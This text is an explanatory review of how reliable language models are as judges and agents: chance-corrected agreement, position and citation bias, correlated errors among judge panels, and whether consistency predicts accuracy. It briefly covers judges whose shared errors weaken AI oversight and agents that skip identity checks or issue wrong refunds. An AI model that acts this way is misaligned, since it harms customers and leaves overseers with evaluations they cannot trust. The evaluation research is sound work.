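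Ties are a more likely explanation. The study's exact match excludes every pair that people called a tie. The paper doesn't say that kappa excludes them too, and a chance level of one third makes sense only if ties are among the labels. In the original MT-Bench paper, Zheng and colleagues reported results with and without ties separately. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time when ties were excluded, against a chance level of 50%. The chance level was 33% when ties were included.

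| Pairs included | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ties | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Without ties, but with the chance level for three labels | 85% | 33% | 0.78 |
| With ties | 65% | 33% | 0.48 |

Counting ties could plausibly lower agreement from 85% to 65%. If people called 23% of the pairs ties and the judge matched none of them, overall agreement would be 0.77 × 85%, or about 65%. If people called a third of the pairs ties, the judge would need to match about a quarter of those to reach the same 65%. Ties would also explain why the gap is so similar for strong and weak judges, because the human ties are the same for all of them. Correcting for chance agreement of one third would account for only 7 to 11 of the 34 to 41 points.

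RewardBench is a useful comparison because it has only two labels. With chance agreement of 50%, the gap between exact match and kappa should equal the share of wrong verdicts, which averages 8.8% on RewardBench. The study reports an average gap of about 10 points, so the correction for chance explains most of the gap.

On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher exact-match score than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.964 against 0.956) but a lower kappa (0.841 against 0.875). Both models judged the same pairs, so chance agreement is unlikely to explain the reversal. Exact match may also leave out pairs that the judge itself called a tie.

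Norman and colleagues are still right that exact match alone is a poor headline figure. But the MT-Bench gap probably comes mostly from how judges handle ties, which may not matter to an evaluator who only needs to know which of two clearly different answers is better. The evaluator should compute both measures on the same pairs and report agreement on ties separately.

### How much the benchmark matters

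The judges' order also changed between benchmarks. The abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places and a passage in the results gives 15. The paper's own table supports 15, since Llama 3.3 70B ranks 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. (The paper also says that two judges stayed in the top three throughout, but Claude Opus 4.6 was fourth on RewardBench, which leaves only Gemini 3.1 Pro.)

Most of the instability is between MT-Bench and the other two benchmarks. Spearman's rho, calculated from the published ranks, is 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench, but only about 0.50 between MT-Bench and either of them. This is partly because MT-Bench barely separates the judges. Those ranked 5th to 17th have kappas between 0.430 and 0.465, so tiny differences move a judge many places. The benchmarks also measure different things, since an answer that people prefer isn't always correct.

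However, close scores don't fully explain Llama 3.3 70B's fall. Its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.28, despite a test-retest reliability of 0.892. Claude Opus 4.6's kappa was 0.88.

### The five-step protocol

From these results, Norman and colleagues derive five checks to carry out before deploying a judge:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to exact match, and treat the chance-corrected figure as the main one.
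2. Run every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the evaluation at least three times at temperature 0, with caching disabled.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The fifth check is oddly narrow, because position bias is just as harmful in a judge with a test-retest reliability of 0.93. The limit of 0.10 is also arbitrary. DeepSeek V3.2 would pass with a position bias of 0.094, but a bias that large could decide a comparison between two nearly equal models. It would be safer to keep running every pair in both orders permanently after validation, and to publish the flip rate.

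The protocol also tests experimentally for only one kind of bias. The study checked for a preference for longer answers by correlating the difference in length with the verdict, and found correlations below 0.011 for every judge. Norman and colleagues suggest that length is now much less of a practical concern. But the correlations are suspiciously small. If the audit used all 2,391 pairs in both orders, sampling error alone would typically produce correlations of around 0.01, yet 17 of the 21 were below 0.005. One possible cause is a mismatch in the coding. For example, if the verdicts switched sides after a swap but the length differences didn't, a real effect would cancel out.

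### Judges that disagree with themselves

A judge's random error stays low at temperature 0 but can be very large with sampling turned on. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models as judges three times each with identical settings. On MT-Bench, Krippendorff's alpha between a judge's own runs was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the comparisons.

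The alphas were higher on SummaC, a benchmark for judging whether a summary is factually consistent with an article, at 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79. Because SummaC has human labels, we can measure how much of a judge's error goes away when the evaluator removes some of the randomness. The figures below are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones. Guessing would give 50%.

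| Judge | Average single run | Majority of three runs | Sampling turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Turning off sampling makes a judge repeat its verdicts, but it didn't make them more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that it hurts performance, although the drops are no larger than the ordinary variation between runs. Voting across runs helped a little. Qwen 3's verdicts were fairly consistent, but the vote was still wrong about 19% of the time, and most of those errors must be ones the model repeats, which more runs would not remove.

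### Separating consistency from agreement with people

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, examine a judge in two stages. They first test whether it is consistent, and then whether its ratings match those of people. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that treats each rating as evidence of a hidden quality. In their version, an answer has a quality θ, and the probability that the judge rates it *k* or higher under a given prompt is

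P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

The slope α measures how sharply the judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones, and each threshold βₖ is the quality at which a rating of *k* or higher becomes more likely than not. Each version of the prompt has its own slope and thresholds, but the answer's quality is the same across versions.

Choi and colleagues altered each prompt by adding typos or line breaks, or by replacing a few words with synonyms. They then calculated how much the spread of quality within each rating varied between versions of the prompt, and accepted a variation of up to 10%. They also calculated a reliability coefficient from the estimated qualities and accepted values of 0.7 or higher. None of the seven judges met both standards on every criterion. More detailed instructions generally made a judge less sensitive to the wording, and switching from a three-point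 to a five-point scale tended to raise the reliability coefficient.

Judges of AI-generated images gave the clearest example of high reliability without agreement with people. Their reliability coefficients were the highest in the study, from 0.80 to 0.96, but the correlation between their ratings and human ratings was close to zero. For text, it was 0.2 to 0.5. Noisy human ratings could explain some of the low correlation because of the square-root limit. But on one image task, the estimated quality leveled off or even fell as the human score rose, which suggests that the judges were rating something different. (The image judges had also failed the test of small prompt changes, so under the study's own rules they shouldn't have reached the second stage.)

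The study's main measure of agreement with people compares the distribution of estimated qualities for a judge with the distribution for people, without matching them answer by answer. If the distributions are symmetric, a judge could rank every answer in reverse and still get a perfect result. The measure also can't detect constant leniency, because a judge that added one point to every rating would have different thresholds but the same estimated qualities. The correlations for individual answers would reveal a reversed ranking but not constant leniency.

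Leniency is easy to see in Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*. They took 1,000 mental-health conversations, each with one human reply and nine replies from language models, and had three people with psychiatric training rate every reply from 1 to 5 on seven attributes. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the same replies. The researchers averaged the ratings for each model and calculated both kinds of ICC between judges and experts, leaving out a judge's ratings of its own replies. (Here, a high ICC for consistency means that a judge's scores rise and fall with the experts' scores, not that the judge repeats itself.)

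GPT-4o's empathy ratings had an ICC of 0.84 for consistency but only 0.29 for absolute agreement. It ranked the models much as the experts did, but its ratings were 0.82 points too high on average. All four judges rated empathy too high, by 0.58 to 0.82 points, so a panel of them would have done the same. An evaluator can subtract an offset like this, but only after estimating it from human ratings.

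Safety had nearly the opposite pattern. The judges' average ratings were only 0.12 to 0.25 points too high, but the ICC for consistency ranged from 0.26 to 0.69. Subtracting an offset wouldn't help here, because the judges and the experts disagreed about which models were safer.

Badawi and colleagues suggest that rating safety may need specialist knowledge that the judges lack. Part of the reason may simply be that there were few real differences in safety to detect. The experts' average safety ratings for the nine models all fell between 4.46 and 4.96 out of 5, and o4-mini's average was 4.97. This doesn't explain why o4-mini's ICC for consistency was only 0.34 for relevance, because the experts' ratings were about as spread out for relevance as for understanding, where its ICC was 0.87.

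With only nine models, all these coefficients are imprecise. The 95% interval for o4-mini on safety runs from 0.08 to 0.70. The study's labels of "good", "moderate" and "poor" reliability depend only on the width of the interval, so a judge with a precisely measured ICC of 0.1 would be labelled "good".

### Why several judges can share an error

Using several judges protects against bias only if they make different errors. Suppose three judges each give the right yes-or-no verdict 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time and all three are wrong 0.8% of the time, so a unanimous verdict is right about 98% of the time. If they always make the same errors, every verdict is unanimous but still right only 80% of the time. Agreement between the judges can't show which case applies, since shared errors would also produce perfect agreement.

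Different language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if each had picked a wrong answer at random. For 349 models on mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

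Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so two models could agree on them without learning them from a common source. The result is the same for an evaluator. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure that also accounts for the probabilities models assign to each option. A panel of the best models from different companies is therefore less independent than it looks.

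Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when an evaluator uses one model's answers as the answer key for another. The second model's apparent accuracy is then

P(both right) + P(both wrong with the same answer)

Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions and the other model on 60%. They are both right on 55% and both wrong on 15%. If they choose the same wrong answer on a third of the questions that both get wrong, the other model's apparent accuracy is 55% + 5% = 60%, which happens to be correct. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those questions, its apparent accuracy is 55% + 9% = 64%. For two closely related models that nearly always make the same mistake, it approaches 70%.

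Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially ones from the same company, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they shared the error. They understated the accuracy of models better than themselves because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they got wrong themselves. Such a judge makes the models look more similar in accuracy than they are, and does so in the same way on every run.

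Voting among models doesn't solve the problem. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right on about 98% of questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote doesn't show which model to believe.

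Anand found that adding judges to a panel raised its reliability more than its agreement with experts on news summaries. Shared errors can also explain this kind of result. If every judge gives extra credit for the same irrelevant feature, averaging more judges' scores measures that feature more precisely.

### Planted cases and human labels

Swapping the order of two answers reveals only whether a judge favors a position. A judge that favors answers with citations will pick the same answer in both orders and on every rerun. To detect that preference, an evaluator needs pairs for which the correct verdict is known in advance.

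Zhao and colleagues built pairs of answers with the same content and added source labels or other signs of evidence to one answer in each pair. The correct verdict was a tie. On HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several documents, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 50.9% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. To find the cause, the researchers tried versions with only some of the added material. Source labels alone had one of the strongest effects, while extra length didn't account for the preference.

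Stricter instructions to ignore citations removed the preference, but they also led the judges to return ties where people saw a real difference, for example when the answer without citations had the more complete reasoning. An evaluator who tested only pairs of equal quality would have missed this, because a judge that always returns "tie" gets all of them right. The correct verdict therefore needs to vary across the planted pairs. Zhao and colleagues had more success with a two-step method, in which one call removes the citations and a second compares what is left. It picked the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of the pairs with a real difference in quality.

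Passing an easy planted test is only weak evidence that a judge is accurate. In the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, the judges always called a tie between two identical answers. But when the researchers padded answers by rewording a list and adding it again, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. GPT-4 also judged answers to ten math questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, including on at least one elementary problem that it could solve by itself. With a reference solution in the prompt, this fell to 3 of 20. With few-shot examples, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts after the answers were swapped in 77.5% of cases, up from 65%, but the researchers warned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

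If a judge makes no errors on *n* planted cases, its true error rate on similar cases could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 cases without an error.

Planted cases test only the biases that someone has thought of. Human labels on a random sample of real answers can also reveal unexpected ones, and they give the error rates needed to correct a judge's results. Suppose people's labels show that a judge passes 95% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If it passes 80% of a model's answers, the share that are really good is

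(0.80 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.77

The correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same on the tested model's answers as on the labeled sample. Kim and colleagues found that judges are more lenient toward models that share their errors, and therefore recommend calibrating each combination of judge and model separately.

Human raters make errors too. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that existing benchmarks rarely show whether human raters agree with themselves, and many don't have enough ratings to show whether they agree with one another. Only 761 of MT-Bench's roughly 2,400 comparisons have two or more human ratings. On SummEval, a set of rated news summaries, agreement between experts was 0.41 in the first round of ratings and 0.71 in the second. Human raters can also share a bias, such as a liking for confident answers. When an answer can be checked directly, for example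 by running code or verifying a calculation, that check is better evidence than a rating from either a judge or a human.

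## Testing whether consistency predicts correctness

An evaluator without an answer key can still ask a model the same question twice and check whether the answers agree. How useful this is for judging correctness depends on how strongly consistency and correctness are correlated, and researchers hold two views on this question.

One view treats consistency as a separate property to report next to accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies this view to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. Its argument, borrowed from aviation and nuclear engineering, is that two agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which its operator can identify and exclude, while the other fails on different tasks every time. The average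 success rate doesn't show this difference. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, that accuracy is "about the rate of failures while reliability is about the nature of failures".

Caspar Oesterheld hopes to use consistency where no answer key exists. People are often confident about how two answers should relate without knowing either answer. For example, nobody can mark a model's answer on whether insects are conscious, but nearly everyone agrees that rewording the question shouldn't change the answer. Such checks take little human work, because models can write the rewordings and software can compare the replies. If more consistent models also reasoned better, consistency could be used to score models on philosophy and similar subjects, and perhaps to train them.

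The two positions can both be right, since consistency can be worth reporting separately from accuracy and still be correlated with it. But using consistency to predict correctness requires a correlation strong enough to act on, and some of that correlation follows from arithmetic.

### The limit that disagreement puts on accuracy

Suppose a model answers a set of questions twice, each question has one right answer, and the two runs agree on a share *c* of the questions. Where the runs agree, both can be right. Where they disagree, at most one can be. The average accuracy of the two runs is therefore at most

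c + (1 − c)/2 = (1 + c)/2

When two runs give different answers to a question, at least one is wrong, so if they agree on 80% of questions, their average accuracy can't exceed 90%. Agreement doesn't set a lower limit on accuracy, because a perfectly consistent model can be wrong every time.

Accuracy is often well below this limit. In *SCORE*, Qwen2-7B's answers to differently worded prompts matched in 49.1% of pairs, which limits its accuracy to about 75%. Its actual accuracy was between 41% and 45%.

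The upper limit on accuracy is slightly lower for identical, independent reruns. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, two runs are both correct with probability *p*², so they agree at least that often. The average of *p*² across questions is at least the square of the average *p*, so the agreement rate *c* is at least the square of the accuracy, and accuracy is at most √*c*. With 49% agreement, the limit is 70% instead of 74.5%.

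The first formula also implies that an accuracy of *a* requires agreement of at least 2*a* − 1. At 60% accuracy, agreement can be anywhere from 20% to 100%, but at 95% accuracy it must be at least 90%, so high accuracy leaves little room for agreement to vary. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would be perfectly consistent, but argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep building harder benchmarks. In the blog post, they estimate that autonomous agents in high-stakes work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before consistency stopped mattering as a separate concern.

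Agreement can still raise the odds that an answer is right. Suppose a model knows the answer to 70% of questions, has a fixed wrong belief about 10%, and guesses between a right and a wrong answer on the other 20%. Its accuracy is 80%. Among the questions on which it gives the same answer in five runs, its accuracy is 87%, because it rarely guesses the same way five times. More runs would raise this to at most 87.5%, because the model repeats its fixed wrong answers as consistently as the right answers it knows.

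Without an answer key, the evaluator can estimate how much the model is guessing, but can't tell from repeated answers how many of the other 80% of questions the model knows and how many it consistently gets wrong. The model's accuracy depends on that split. Mixtral-8x7B, for instance, was right on only 71% of the general-knowledge questions it answered consistently. Semantic entropy has the same limitation for free text, since it is also zero when all the responses make the same false claim.

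### Two agents with the same success rate

Agent A always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 40. Agent B solves every task with a probability of 0.6. Over five runs they look like this:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in a single run | 60% | 60% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 60% | 8% |
| Tasks solved in at least one of five runs | 60% | 99% |
| Pairs of runs with the same outcome | 100% | 52% |

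The 8% is 0.6 to the fifth power. Pan and colleagues recommend measuring an agent's consistency with this kind of figure, the share of tasks on which all repeated trials succeed. A benchmark that runs each task once can't distinguish A from B.

Rabanser and colleagues prefer an agent like A, because its developers can study the 40 failures and its operator can send those tasks to people. But identifying the failures requires graded results, since A's runs agree as completely on the failures as on the successes. B is better where failure is easy to detect and harmless. If the task is to write a program that passes a set of tests, B can keep trying and will solve 99% of the tasks within five attempts, while a second attempt doesn't help A. A is safer for tasks like refunding a customer, which can't be run five times to keep the best result.

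### Separating an agent's consistency from its success

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. They ran each agent five times on each task, with the temperature set to 0 wherever the provider allowed it, so most of the variation came from sources such as rounding and server load.

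By "reliability" they mean dependable operation, as engineers do, and not the psychometric share of variance. Their overall score is the average of three parts:

- *Consistency* averages how stable an agent's outcomes, actions and costs are over the five runs.
- *Robustness* is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The changes are injected tool failures, new data formats and paraphrased instructions.
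- *Predictability* is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average of (confidence − outcome)². After each task the agent states its confidence, from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

For the stability of outcomes, they calculate the share *p* of runs in which an agent solves a task, and then average over tasks:

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The score is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*)/0.25, where *p* is the agent's success rate, *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of the outcomes, and 0.25 is the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have. For actions, one measure compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs, and another compares the order in which the actions occur.

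These formulas are meant to keep accuracy out of the score. Outcome consistency scores repeated failure as highly as repeated success, and the robustness ratio is the same for a fall from 80% to 60% as for a fall from 40% to 30%. But the evaluator still needs to know which runs succeeded, so outcome consistency can't be measured without an answer key. It also counts two failed runs as consistent even if they ended with different wrong answers.

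Outcome consistency is only partly separate from accuracy. Because an average of squares can't be smaller than the square of the average, outcome consistency is at least (2*a* − 1)² for an agent with accuracy *a*. That minimum is 0.04 at 60% accuracy and 0.81 at both 95% and 5%, so an agent that fails nearly every task will score high on consistency. This may partly explain why small models often matched or beat large ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, but also note that low accuracy on hard tasks can produce consistent failure.

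Measuring consistency from only five runs also makes agents look more consistent than they are. Agent B's true outcome consistency is 0.04, but its expected score from five runs is about 0.23, because in so few runs it will by chance solve some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. An agent whose success depended on a coin flip would have an expected score of 0.20.

Dividing by *a*(1 − *a*) instead of 0.25 would do more to remove the effect of accuracy. The score would then be

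1 − (average of p(1 − p)) / (a(1 − a))

This ratio is the reliability of a single run. It is the same ratio that came to 0.66 in the car wash example, with tasks in place of models. With enough runs, it is 1 for agent A and 0 for agent B, and two such agents with any other success rate would get the same values. The ratio is undefined for an agent that always succeeds or always fails.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases in the study, while the overall score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The blog post's outcome consistency scores of 30% to 75% come from the preprint, which used a formula containing a mistake that the published version corrects. Agents tended to choose the same types of action in each run, but in a different order. Most handled tool failures and new formats well. They had more trouble with paraphrased instructions, particularly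 on GAIA, where an agent that reads a request slightly differently may search the web for something else.

Newer models, especially Anthropic's, are better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA, models' ability to predict which tasks they will fail stagnated or got worse. On τ-bench, most models' stated confidence did not distinguish the tasks they had solved from those they had failed.

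The formulas probably don't explain the slow progress of the stronger models. An agent that states its overall success rate *a* as its confidence on every task gets a predictability score of 1 − *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%. The minimum score for outcome consistency also rises as accuracy goes from 50% to 90%. Higher accuracy alone should therefore have raised the overall score, which makes a nearly flat score more striking. For weak models that improve toward 50%, the same formulas lower the score. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one set of agent software for each, and one benchmark has just 26 tasks.

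### Why the study reports safety separately

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall average. GPT-4o read the record of each run and looked for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check. Their safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

where the severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. They argue that an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% shouldn't earn a good mark because the harm is rare, and that averaging safety with consistency would hide it. They want deployers to treat safety as a hard constraint.

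The safety score is also an average and has the same weakness on a smaller scale. An agent scores 0.99 whether it commits a violation of the highest severity on 1% of tasks or minor violations on 4% of them. The study's counts of violations by severity are more useful than the score. With 26 tasks and five runs each, an agent with a 1% chance of a severe violation in each run would have about a 27% chance of completing all 130 runs without one.

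A high consistency score says nothing about this either way. An agent that skips the identity check on every call is perfectly consistent.

### Using consistency where no answer key exists

Oesterheld tested whether models that are more consistent are also better at judging arguments. He used LMCA, a dataset in which models score critiques on conceptual questions. He had models reword 398 of the critiques slightly and approved each rewording by hand. A consistent judge should give a critique and its rewording the same score on average, so he sampled 20 to 40 scores for each version.

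The obvious way to measure inconsistency is to square the difference between the two average scores. This overstates it, because two averages of random samples almost always differ a little. Oesterheld therefore subtracts the part that sampling alone would produce. For *n* samples of each version, his estimate is

(difference between the sample averages)² − (variance of version 1 + variance of version 2)/n

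Suppose a judge's scores for both versions have the same true average and a standard deviation of 0.2. With 20 samples of each, the squared difference between the sample means averages 0.004. The correction is also 0.004, so the estimate averages zero, as it should, though single estimates can be negative. The outcome consistency score for agents has no such correction, which is why agent B's expected score from five runs is 0.23.

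A judge could still get a perfect result by giving every critique the same score. To prevent this, Oesterheld divides by the variance of the judge's scores over the whole dataset. The final figure is how much a judge's scores differ between equivalent critiques, relative to how much they differ between critiques in general.

He then correlated inconsistency with the judge's loss, a weighted rate of putting two critiques in the wrong order. Higher values are worse on both measures, so a positive correlation means that more consistent judges tend to be better.

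| What varied | Number | Pearson correlation | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, without one outlier | 32 | 0.38 (p = 0.030) | 0.36 (p = 0.042) |
| Models, with the outlier | | 0.19 (p = 0.30) | 0.35 (p = 0.046) |
| Prompts and temperatures for GPT-5 Nano | 116 | 0.24 (p = 0.0095) | 0.28 (p = 0.0024) |
| Prompts and temperatures for Claude Haiku 3 | 105 | 0.03 (p = 0.78) | 0.13 (p = 0.19) |

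The outlier, a Qwen3 model, was about ten times as inconsistent as the next-worst model, which halved the Pearson correlation but hardly changed rho.

The comparison between models is less useful, even though it shows a higher correlation. Larger and newer models tend to do better at most things, so general capability could produce the correlation even if consistency had no predictive value of its own. A commenter on Oesterheld's post, who has studied rewording with colleagues, raises this problem and reports that consistency clearly increases with capability. There were exceptions, such as GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model that was among the most consistent.

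Developers can vary the prompt themselves, and doing so holds the model fixed. The prompts combined randomly chosen instructions and examples that experts had written or selected. For GPT-5 Nano, the more consistent prompts tended to produce better judgments, but the correlation was weak, at 0.24, and accounted for only about 6% of the variance in the loss. The true relationship may be stronger, because both measures were so noisy that nearly all the confidence intervals overlapped, and the square-root limit applies here. If each measure had a reliability of 0.4, for example, an observed correlation of 0.24 would correspond to a correlation of 0.60 between the true values.

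The denominator could also account for some of the correlation. If a prompt makes the judge give nearly every critique the same score, there is little variance to divide by, which raises the inconsistency figure. The same prompt may also make the judge worse at ranking. If so, the correlation would partly reflect how well the judge distinguishes between critiques.

Haiku 3 showed almost no relationship, and Oesterheld can't collect more data because Anthropic has retired the model. With about a hundred prompts for each model, the gap between 0.24 and 0.03 could easily be chance. He describes the experiment as small and preliminary. It gives some reason to think consistency is informative about competence on questions without an answer key, but the evidence is far too weak to justify using consistency to choose between two particular prompts.

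### Logical checks on forecasts

Forecasting questions do have answers, but they arrive late. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used this delay to test whether consistency measured today predicts accuracy measured later. They asked models for probabilities on sets of logically related questions, each in a separate call, and checked the replies against ten rules of probability. Three of the rules are:

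- negation: P(A) + P(not A) = 1
- consequence: if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B)
- conditional probability: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

To put violations of different rules on one scale, they treat the probabilities as prices in a betting market and calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can bet against both and make money whoever wins. For negation, with *p* for the event and *q* for its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

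−2 × log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The measure is 0.010 for probabilities of 50% and 60%, the threshold Paleka and colleagues set for failing a check. Probabilities of 89% and 1% are also ten points away from totalling 100%, but their violation is worse, at 0.057, because an error of a few points matters more when a probability is close to 0.

The forecasters came from eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with and without instructions to reason step by step. The questions included 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. All concerned events after the models' training data ended. The Brier score again measured accuracy. Forecasters that broke the rules more often also made worse forecasts. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules, including conditional probability, but for others it was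 weak. Paleka and colleagues left out any forecaster that did worse than always answering 50%, because including those would have made the correlation look stronger.

The always-50% forecaster may help explain why the rules differ so much. It passes seven of the ten checks without using any information about the questions, and checks that can be passed this way probably reveal little about a forecaster's knowledge. For example, it passes negation because 50% and 50% add up to 100%, but it fails conditional probability because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

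No set of logical checks can guarantee that forecasts are correct. Paleka and colleagues designed their rules so that every possible combination of real outcomes satisfies them. A forecaster could therefore imagine one detailed future, give 100% to everything that happens in it and 0% to everything else, and pass all ten checks. If none of the imagined events happened, the forecasts would be as inaccurate as possible.

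The same holds for properties that have nothing to do with the future. Take any yes-or-no feature of a statement, such as whether the first person it names is a woman. A model that answers "true" when the feature is present and "false" when it isn't, and reverses its answer for the negated statement, will pass every negation check. So if someone tries to find what a model believes by searching its internal workings for a signal that satisfies the negation rule, they may find this feature instead. Consistency checks exclude only signals that contradict themselves, which leaves endlessly many that are unrelated to truth.

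A correlation above 0.9 is compatible with this, because ordinary models don't forecast from a single imagined future. Among the tested models, those that made less logically consistent forecasts also knew less or reasoned worse. This pattern was found in eight models from one period, and it may not hold for forecasters selected or trained to pass the checks. The study also includes 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so researchers will eventually learn whether the relationship extends to long-range forecasts.

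### When a model checks its own work

Developers often have a model review its own output, for example by asking it to write a program and then look for bugs in it. This works only if the model applies the same standards both times. To test whether models do this, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked a model to produce something with a particular property and then, in a second call, asked the same model whether the result had that property.

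Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 12 types of consistency test on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then answers it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.40. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line on a soccer field, listed its attributes, and then answered that the line did not have all of them. These results weren't mainly random, because when the researchers repeated 200 individual tests five times each, an average of 92% of the runs gave the most common result.

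They then compared this self-consistency with mistakes that physicians had confirmed in models' medical advice. For 440 combinations of a model and a medical concept, such as triage, they calculated how many of the known mistakes the model repeated. They also adjusted for the model's accuracy on medical exam questions. More self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. An increase of 0.1 in self-consistency went with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

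If this holds up, choosing the most self-consistent model for medical work would be a bad policy. But the 440 observations are weaker evidence than they appear, because self-consistency varied mainly between models, and there were only ten. When Mancoridis and Hitzig accounted for the correlation between observations from the same model, the p-value rose from below one in a million to 0.036. Within a single model, self-consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66), so it wouldn't help someone decide which of a model's answers to trust.

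Much of the effect also came from one of the 12 tests, in which the model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. This resembles a common failure in triage, where a model gives roughly the right advice but leaves out the warning signs that should send a patient to hospital. A model that accepts incomplete reasoning in the test may well accept it in its own advice, in which case the test would measure low standards as much as consistency.

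A tendency to say "yes" is another possible explanation. In these tests, a model counts as consistent when it confirms that its output meets the requirement, so a model that approves whatever it reads can score well. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this habit from self-consistency. They also warn that how the mistakes were collected could affect the results. For instance, if some came from models in the study, those models would look more prone to them.

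Their result points in the opposite direction from Oesterheld's comparison of models, but the two are compatible because they measured different things. He measured whether a judge's scores stay the same after a rewording, and they measured whether a model approves of its own work. A model can do well on the first measure because it understands the material, and on the second because it is uncritical. The claim that consistent models are more accurate is therefore too vague to test until someone specifies what the model is asked to repeat.

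Disagreement can still help detect errors, because answers that contradict each other can't all be correct. Mancoridis and Hitzig describe SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that asks a model the same thing several times and treats statements on which the samples differ as probably fabricated. Statements on which the samples agree may still be false, so they need another source of evidence.

### Training for consistency

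If consistency and accuracy are correlated, it's tempting to train a model to be consistent and expect accuracy to follow. A small calculation shows what agreement alone rewards. Suppose a question has one right answer and one tempting wrong one, and the model gives the right answer with probability *p*. Two independent runs agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement is lowest at *p* = 0.5 and rises in both directions, so training that rewards agreement will tend to push *p* up to 1 if it starts above 0.5 and down to 0 if it starts below. The model ends up always giving the answer it used to give most often.

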